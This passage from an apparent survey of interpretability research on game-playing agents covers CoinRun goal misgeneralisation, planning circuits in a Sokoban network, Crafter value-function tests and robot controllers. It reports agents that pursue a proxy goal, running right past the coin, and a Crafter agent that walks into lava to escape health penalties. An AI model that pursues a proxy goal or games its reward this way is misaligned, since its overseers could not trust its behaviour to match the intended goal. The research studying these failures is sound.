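Concept-bottleneck trees did better, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. Part of this advantage comes from their inputs, which Delfosse and colleagues extracted from the game's memory, so a change of colour need not affect the positions the tree receives. A robot with a camera has no such memory to read. Blüml and colleagues found that controllers given objects as input still did badly on most changes to the gameplay.

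To imitate an imperfect extractor, Delfosse and colleagues hid objects 5% of the time and added random errors to their positions. The controllers learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, this test used the neural networks that choose actions from the relations, before they were distilled into trees, so it does not show how well the readable trees would perform under the same conditions.

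The trees also depend heavily on the relations that people provide. To return a ball, a controller must compare the ball's height with its paddle's. A neural network can subtract one height from the other in a single weighted sum. An ordinary tree tests one number at a time, so unless it is given the vertical distance, it needs many tests to approximate the comparison. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games and the networks in only one.

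Somebody also has to decide which concepts are irrelevant. Colour does not matter in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones. Playing that game also requires a description of the maze, which the current relations do not provide because they include distances between objects but not the walls between them. Delfosse and colleagues leave mazes to future work.

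## CoinRun: a network that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin

Pong is the same every time, and researchers discovered the agents' reliance on the opponent by altering the game. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a program generates each level at random, so researchers can choose how many levels to train a network on and then test it on others. They have used the game to test the idea that training a network to generalise better also makes it easier to interpret, because a network trained on enough varied levels has to recognise objects instead of memorising moves.

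Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Chasms, moving enemies and stationary buzzsaws lie in between, and a collision ends the run. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The network receives a 64 by 64 pixel picture centred on the character. The shades of two small squares in the corner show the character's horizontal and vertical speed, so the network can choose an action from a single picture.

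### The gap between familiar and new levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained networks with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They also trained some on a new level in every run, about two million levels in all. They then tested each network on unseen levels from the same generator. The generalisation gap is the difference between its success rates on training levels and on unseen ones. The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five training runs:

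| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both kinds of network completed nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones, a weakness the training score did not reveal. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between training and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points to less than two, and the deeper network needed far fewer levels to close it.

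Cobbe and colleagues also improved performance on unseen levels while keeping the training set fixed at 500 levels. They used standard methods, such as covering random parts of the picture with coloured rectangles during training. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these methods.

By this measure, the deeper network trained on unlimited levels generalised almost perfectly.

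### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested them with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still jumped over chasms and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes collecting it by accident on the way.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define it with two rewards. The intended reward R is for touching the coin, and R′ is for reaching the right-hand end. In training, a controller that is optimal for R′ is also optimal for R. When the coin moves, the agent still runs to the right-hand end and loses much of the reward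 under R. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, because otherwise it fails for lack of ability. In all these definitions, "reach the end" is a description that predicts what the agent does, and the network need not contain an explicit goal.

Tests on unseen levels could not have revealed the problem because the original generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end. In every such level, an agent that runs to the end earns the same reward as one that fetches the coin. The generalisation gap measures how well an agent copes with new arrangements of obstacles, which did vary in training. Shah and colleagues drew their training levels from a pool of almost 100 million and still obtained an agent that ran past the coin.

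The reward was correct, unlike in Kangaroo, but both strategies earned it during training. Koch and colleagues suggest that networks learn to run right because that is simpler to carry out. In another of their tests, agents that had learned to fetch a yellow gem in a maze had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and they almost always went to the star. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the learning algorithm.

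### How much variety fixes it

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. At 2%, the share of test runs in which the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end fell by about two thirds, and higher percentages lowered it further. More runs ended with the agent dying or getting stuck, which offset some of this gain.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. An agent trained on ordinary levels scored almost the same whether the moved coin was visible or invisible, which suggests it collected coins only when it happened to run into them. In *CoinRun videos*, a set of randomly selected recordings from this work, the agent dodges monsters on its way to the end of the level, and the run times out with no reward.

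They then trained agents with the coin at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length. These agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including positions far from any in training. Even this small variation in the coin's position made running right and fetching the coin earn different rewards, and the agents learned to fetch the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues report that a standard agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A simple program that cycled through three rightward moves, whatever was on the screen, collected the coin in 55.50%, so the agent's success rate is not strong evidence that it had learned to seek the coin. They think the agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding obstacles and not getting stuck.

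Their own method raised the rate to 71.70%. It used pictures from the new levels, without any reward, to produce two candidate goals. A person chose the right one, and the agent trained further on the new levels. The method is proprietary, so the result would be hard for other researchers to check. It also requires access to the new conditions before the agent is put to use.

All these remedies are easy to apply once somebody knows that the coin's position matters. For Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty is that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety. A designer who thought of moving the coin would hardly need a test to reveal the problem, because they would already suspect that its position mattered.

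### Finding objects inside the network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already examined the internals of a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained it on ordinary levels for about two billion steps. It had five convolutional layers and produced a probability for each action and a single value. Because the coin is the only reward, the value estimates the probability of completing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a certain success 50 steps away has a value of about 0.95.

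They wanted to know which objects raised or lowered this estimate. Instead of making a saliency map of the screen, they looked at the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. Each channel responds to some pattern at every position in the picture. If A(x) stands for the layer's activations for picture x, and F for the calculation that turns them into a value, the attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

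where α runs from 0 to 1 and ⊙ means that each activation is multiplied by its own integral. In effect, the method increases all activations together from zero to their actual levels and credits each one with its share of the change in value. The shares add up to the difference between the value of the picture and the value when all activations are zero.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, c for the coin and w for the wall at the end of the level, and the value is c × w. If both are 1, the value is 1, and the coin and the wall each receive an attribution of 0.5. A simpler method, which multiplies each activation by the value's sensitivity to it at that point, would give each of them 1, for a total of twice the value. The integral avoids this error, but the coin's attribution of 0.5 still doesn't measure what the coin would contribute without the wall, which in this example is nothing.

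Hilton and colleagues then used a statistical method to combine the channels into a few features, and labelled each feature by looking at the parts of the screen that activated it most. Some features detected coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. The coin feature usually raised the network's value estimate, and the obstacle features usually lowered it.

The network failed in fewer than 1% of levels, and the features helped to explain why. In one run, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw. The network had no memory, so it acted as if the buzzsaw had gone, and the character jumped into it. In another run, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The value once fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook its own crouching character for a buzzsaw. Neither of these last two errors lasted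 long enough to change what the character did.

Hilton and colleagues chose these examples by hand and explained each failure after it happened. Such explanations can be wrong, as Atrey and colleagues had found with saliency maps. Hilton and colleagues did make predictions in another experiment, where they edited the network's weights.

### Blinding the network to one object

If a feature really detects buzzsaws, a network that cannot use it should run into more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Each feature is a direction v in the space of the 32 channels. Hilton and colleagues changed the weights of the next layer so that it would ignore that direction. The effect is to replace each set of activations a with

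a − (a·v / v·v) v

before the next layer uses it. Each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel, so this was roughly the same as setting the weights on that channel to zero.

They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures, as a percentage of all levels:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
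| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits had the predicted effect. Blinding the network to enemies moving left also produced more collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction. The experiment is much better evidence than a labelled picture because it tests whether the network uses the feature.

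The last row shows how incomplete the label was. When the buzzsaws were actually invisible, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels. The edit produced only about two fifths of the increase in collisions that invisibility caused. Hilton and colleagues repeated the edit but could not get beyond about half without damaging the network's other abilities, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Monitoring only the buzzsaw feature would therefore miss some of the buzzsaws the network detected.

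### Does variety make a network readable?

Hilton and colleagues found readable features mainly in the third layer, which locates objects. The level generator randomises these objects' positions, but the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few fixed rules. In line with this limited variety, the earlier layers seemed to detect memorised combinations of colours, and the later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

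This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or rules, tend to arise if and only if training is varied enough at that level. Without variety, a network can succeed by memorising, so it doesn't need features that apply generally. They are less strict about the claim that variety produces readable features, since a network will not learn features that its task doesn't require, however much they vary.

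To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features per network without being told the number. These are the averages:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
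| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Networks that generalised very well had a much larger share of readable features than those that generalised badly, but the two measures did not always rise together. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, success on unseen levels improved by 11 points, while the share of readable features did not increase. From 3,000 to 30,000, success improved by only nine points, but the share of readable features more than doubled.

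The ratings are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues admit that a rater could sometimes guess the number of training levels, because a network trained on few levels could memorise how many steps remained, which made its value estimate rise smoothly during a run. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear.

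A more basic problem is how they defined an interpretable feature. It had to respond consistently to the same objects and affect the value in a way that made sense, so a feature that gave importance to background objects counted against the network. A network can use background objects to recognise a memorised level. The score therefore partly measures overfitting, and some of its relationship with generalisation follows from the definition. Separate ratings for consistency and for sensible effects would have helped to show how much.

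Other evidence complicates the hypothesis. Hilton and colleagues tried to make the early layers more readable by training on randomly generated images of the game's objects and by adding noise to the picture. To test whether this worked, they generated pictures that would strongly activate a chosen part of the network, but the pictures were still only clouds of colour. They suspect the added variety did not help because simple visual shortcuts were still enough to solve the game.

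The network's design mattered too. Hilton and colleagues had reduced the number of convolutional layers from 12 to five, which gathered the features for objects into one layer instead of spreading them over several. More varied levels might not have produced such readable features in the original design. The researchers describe their hypothesis as "highly unproven", and results from one game with two networks per condition can establish only a promising association.

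### The feature for coins

Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature that raised the value estimate, as one would expect if the agent had learned to pursue coins. Their analysis did not reveal that it hadn't. When other researchers later ran the same published network in levels with a moved coin, it ran past the coin, as the agents trained by Koch and colleagues had done. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change.

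The analysis contained a clue in its explanation of why features sometimes affected the value in the wrong direction. Hilton and colleagues pointed out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by two percentage points there, a network might add one for each, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. By the same reasoning, it might add two for the wall and none for the coin. The researchers treated this ambiguity as a difficulty in reading the attributions and did not ask what the agent would do if the coin and the wall were in different places.

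They could also have made the coin invisible in ordinary levels, as they did with buzzsaws. If the agent had completed just as many levels, that would have shown it did not need to see the coin. This would have been a good reason to move the coin and test whether the agent ignored it, though it would not have proved that the agent would.

The coin is also an awkward case for the diversity hypothesis, because the network had an apparently readable feature for it even though the coin's place at the end of the level never varied. One could reply that the hypothesis concerns objects in general, whose arrangement did vary. Even so, people could label a feature clearly and still be mistaken about what the agent was trying to do. The raters would have counted a positive effect for coins as sensible, because they judged features by how the game ought to be played.

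In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues averaged the value function's output over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels and compared images with and without a coin. The value was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Their pixel maps were harder to interpret. The end wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but the maps did not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

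Even a correct reading of the value function would not have predicted the agent's behaviour, because in PPO the value function guides training but does not choose the actions. Koch and colleagues replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one that the character could pass through. The value was highest just before the wall, so an agent that acted on it would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it kept running right and passed through.

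## Sokoban and Crafter: finding plans and world knowledge inside trained networks

Researchers found features for coins and buzzsaws inside the CoinRun network, but these did not reveal where the agent was heading. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, other researchers read the agent's route in advance from inside its network, changed it, and worked out much of how the network produces it. In a study of the survival game Crafter, researchers edited the game state to see how a network's value estimate changed.

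### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes and an 8 by 8 playing area.

Guez and colleagues designed the network in 2019. It is model-free, meaning it learns from reward alone, without a separate program to predict what a move will do to the board. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number, or activation, for every square. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

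Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels when it had extra computing time before its first move. This suggested that it was planning, although a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for a plan inside the network.

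### Predicting moves from activations

A linear probe is a small model that uses weighted sums of a network's activations to predict something. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They got the correct answers by letting the agent play each level to the end.

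Each of the simplest probes received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. It calculated five weighted sums, one per answer, and output the answer with the highest sum. With only 160 weights, it could hardly have computed a route by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the picture of the board instead of the activations, and these did much worse, so the network's own processing had produced the information.

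A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information the probe finds. Like a distilled tree, the probe may rely on something that is only correlated with what the network uses.

To test whether a network uses some information, researchers change the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. This is called a causal intervention. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this on difficult levels. If h is the list of activations and p is the probe's list of weights for one answer, the probe's score for that answer is h·p, the sum of each activation times its weight. To raise the score to a target α, they replaced h with

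h + max(0, α − h·p) p / (p·p)

which is the smallest change that reaches the target. With h = (2, 1), p = (3, 4) and α = 30, the score starts at 10. The formula adds 0.8 times p, so the activations become (4.4, 4.2) and the score becomes 30.

The table compares the F1 scores of four probes with how often an intervention changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score measures how well a probe predicts by combining the share of its predictions that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. The maximum score is 100.

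| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best case counts an intervention as successful if any of the alternative directions worked, because the agent seldom made a push that would obviously get a box stuck. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but intervening with it rarely changed what the agent did. The network may still use the information, because Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations for only one square, and those for other squares may have still contained the old plan.

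### Making the agent take the longer route

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had set off along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

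These are the success rates on 200 levels of each type, which they made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes diverted the agent too, with widely varying results, so disturbing the network explains some of the successes, but it can't explain most of them, especially in the third layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes also decoded a different route from the activations afterwards, which suggests that the intervention had changed the whole plan as well as the next move.

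### Extra computing time

If the activations contain an unfinished plan, the plan should improve as the network keeps computing. Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over these passes.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that six extra steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, although their 2025 paper gives the same figure for ten extra steps. The benefit was larger on levels with long solutions. The agent could solve some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels.

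The probes also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level. The box probe's F1 score was 51 when a circle started, compared with 68 at the same point in other levels. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during the circle, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six steps of computing time at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. This suggests that the circles, which could look like a fault, give the network time to plan.

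### How a plan grows across the board

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that the plan can be read from many of them without a probe. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. They call 59 of the channels path channels because they hold the routes of the boxes and the agent. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can represent a plan in which two boxes pass through the same square in different directions at different times.

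The network builds a route as follows:

1. It detects the boxes, the targets and the agent, and activates path channels on nearby squares.
2. Small sets of weights, called kernels, pass the activation from each square to the next. They extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
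3. Obstacles produce negative activation. The same kernels pass it back along the route, which erases a dead end and lets an alternative grow.
4. If two routes compete at a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. When they made the negative activations positive, the neighbouring part of the route remained in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in the channels for the next few moves. When they cut the connections between the competing channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

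Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. Editing the agent channels changed it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probes were less effective because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

The account also implies that the network favours whichever route connects first, which is usually the shortest because routes grow only a few squares at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 moves long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. The activations therefore don't include the reward's penalty for each step, and the usual preference for short routes is a by-product of how routes grow.

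Researchers differ on whether this process counts as search. Bush and colleagues think it closely resembles a search that works from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, because they could not find a value for each plan. In 2025, they argued that the path activations resemble action values and called the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The mechanism only partly supports the comparison with action values, because routes compete but a route's activation does not measure how much reward it would earn.

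### Larger levels

The original network accepts only 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls, because the stage that turns activations into a move needs a fixed number of inputs. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage, which has about 800,000 parameters, with a probe of 135 parameters that works on boards of any size. On medium-difficulty levels, the probe chose the same move as the original stage 77.9% of the time.

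With this change, the network solved 64 of 484 levels in which both sides were longer than ten squares, and 221 of 486 levels of the original size or smaller. On simple levels with a zigzag corridor, it solved boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but none larger, however much extra computing time it had.

The 2025 account attributes this to activation fading as a route grows, which didn't matter on the small training boards because their routes were short. If each square passed on 90% of its activation, for example, 35% would remain after 10 squares and only 4% after 30. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25 squares and a different type of level at 40 by 40. Multiplying all the weights did not work as well, which supports their explanation.

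The repair is fragile, because larger multipliers can make the activations chaotic. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the right multiplier for the 40 by 40 level, but its appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that value.

### How much of the behaviour the account explains

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 75 of the 96 channels and could not interpret the other 21. To measure how much the path channels matter, they erased the information these channels carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing this information from the 37 non-path channels lowered the share by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Most of the long-term planning therefore takes place in the path channels, although the others contribute something.

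The labels are approximate. A weighted sum of simple features, such as the positions of objects and the future moves of boxes, predicted activations with a correlation of 66.4% for the box channels and 50.8% for the agent channels. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because a weighted sum can't capture how a plan develops.

None of these percentages measures how many of the agent's moves the account can predict. Measuring that would require writing the account as a program and comparing its moves with the network's. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully reverse-engineered the network. They can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. They found the same main structures in four other separately trained networks of this design.

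### Editing a survival game

In Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the player gathers materials and makes tools while finding food and water and fighting off creatures. Each of the 22 achievements, such as collecting stone, earns a reward of 1 the first time the player completes it in an episode. Each point of health gained adds 0.1 to the reward, and each point lost subtracts 0.1.

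In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent on Crafter with PPO and studied its critic, which estimates the value of each state. For most tests they used the critic after 10 billion training steps. The agent has no memory and observes only its surroundings, its inventory and its physical condition.

In each test, they changed one or two things in a state, left the rest alone and compared the critic's values. They decided in advance which version ought to have the highest value, then counted how often the critic agreed:

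| What they changed | Expected result | States where it held |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories from early and late in an episode, swapped | The late inventory lowers the value in both scenes | 89.1% |
| Diamond and iron pickaxe, each present or absent | The value is highest with both | 95.6% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe, each present or absent | The value is highest with both | 87.7% |
| Ripe plant replaced by an unripe one | The ripe plant has the higher value | 99.3% |
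| Water nearby, at different levels of thirst and health | Water adds most when drink level and health are both low | 82.3% |
| Cows nearby, at different levels of hunger and health | Cows add most when food level and health are both low | 83.2% |

A critic that assigned values at random would pass the diamond and iron tests 25% of the time and the plant test 50% of the time, so these results are well above chance. Only the plant test results also show how much higher the value was. Ripeness raised it by an average of 0.652, about two thirds of the reward for an achievement.

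Naderi and colleagues also ran the tests on versions of the critic saved during training. The tests were unreliable before the agent had first completed the relevant achievement, and their success rate rose once it began to do so regularly. The agent collected iron in 0.9% of episodes after 10 million steps and 76.5% after 100 million. It collected diamonds in 0.7% of episodes after 100 million steps and 14.9% after a billion.

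### Inventory as a measure of progress

The critic's value starts high in each episode and soon falls to nearly zero, because each achievement gives a reward only once. The critic has no memory, but the inventory indicates how many achievements remain. In one example, Naderi and colleagues added wood, a wooden pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe one at a time to an empty inventory, and the value generally fell.

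Owning a useful tool can lower the value because it shows that the agent has already earned the reward for making it. The inventory is an incomplete record of earned rewards, since waking up is also an achievement but adds nothing to it. The drop in value can also hide other knowledge in the network. For example, collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, but states with stone nearby typically had a lower value when the agent had the pickaxe than when it did not.

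### World model or learned correlations?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, meaning that it has learned how the environment works well enough to predict the future. Their tests support a weaker conclusion, because a critic could pass the diamond test by adding two unrelated bonuses. If it added 0.5 for a diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe, the four values would be 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The state with both would have the highest value, even though the calculation doesn't represent the fact that collecting the diamond requires the pickaxe.

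Extra items usually lower the value, which counts against this explanation. A direct test would compare how much value the diamond adds with and without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for water. In 98.5% of states with low health, nearby water added more value when the agent's drink level was empty than when it was full. Separate bonuses for nearby water and drink level could not produce this result, so the critic combines the two conditions.

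Combining conditions to predict reward is still different from predicting what will happen next. A table of accurate values would pass all the tests without describing how one state leads to another. The critic does more than a table because it applies what it has learned to newly generated maps, but learned combinations of conditions that predict reward could explain the results. The evidence for a partial world model is stronger in Sokoban, where the kernels encode where a push will move a box and the network uses them to build a route.

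The Crafter results also come from a single training run. Naderi and colleagues ran the diamond test only on moments just before the agent collected a diamond, so it does not cover diamonds that are still far away.

### A reward for ending the game

In 69.0% of the 10,000 test episodes, the agent died by entering lava. Dying this way gives no negative reward, while starvation reduces health one point at a time, with a reward of −0.1 for each point lost. Regaining a point later doesn't fully make up for losing it, because later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.018.

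Just before the agent entered lava, the critic's value was negative in 71.8% of cases, and food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2%. Naderi and colleagues infer that the agent ended episodes to avoid losing health. When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped ending episodes this way and collected diamonds and ate plants more often. But the penalty would also have discouraged accidental deaths, so we can't tell from this experiment how many of the first agent's deaths were accidents.

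### From games to physical machines

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of computations inside trained networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for important failures that behavioural tests do not address well. They list false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding as a risk. They also list as an open problem whether methods will transfer beyond transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The Sokoban network is not a transformer, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other types of network may learn a different algorithm for the same game.

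Researchers have begun to apply these methods to robots, particularly those controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose output weights correspond to words such as "slow" or "low", then set the activations of a group of them to a fixed value. In simulation, activating "fast" neurons made the robot's hand move 28% further on average than activating "slow" ones.

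They also tested a real robot arm carrying a toy to a basket. Activating "low" neurons made the arm carry the toy lower, but activating "high" neurons made little difference. In a separate speed test, activating "slow" neurons produced commands for slower movement. However, the arm carried out only the unmodified commands, so this test did not show that it would move more slowly.

Two later works use internal activations to deal with failures. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains a linear classifier on activations from successful and failed runs, then uses the classifier to steer the robot. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses internal features to explain why a robot failed, and changes them only to check that they affect its actions. Häon and colleagues studied models trained to imitate expert demonstrations rather than to learn from reward, so their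 results provide little evidence about controllers with learned value functions.

Reinforcement learning is the leading method for walking robots, but Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues write in *Mind the Phase* (2026) that the controllers' internal representations are still poorly understood. They estimated how many independent ways a controller's output responds to its input at each phase of a stride. This number was associated with how smoothly the robot moved, in simulation and on real hardware. It describes how the controller distributes its capacity, but not what the controller has learned.

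*SleepWalking* (2026) used linear probes on controllers for a humanoid and the four-legged Unitree Go1, which walk without seeing the ground. In the Go1's second hidden layer, a probe recovered the direction of gravity relative to the body with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect prediction). Probes recovered reconstructed estimates of the terrain more easily than the actual terrain. As in Sokoban, showing that the controller uses these estimates when it walks would require an intervention.
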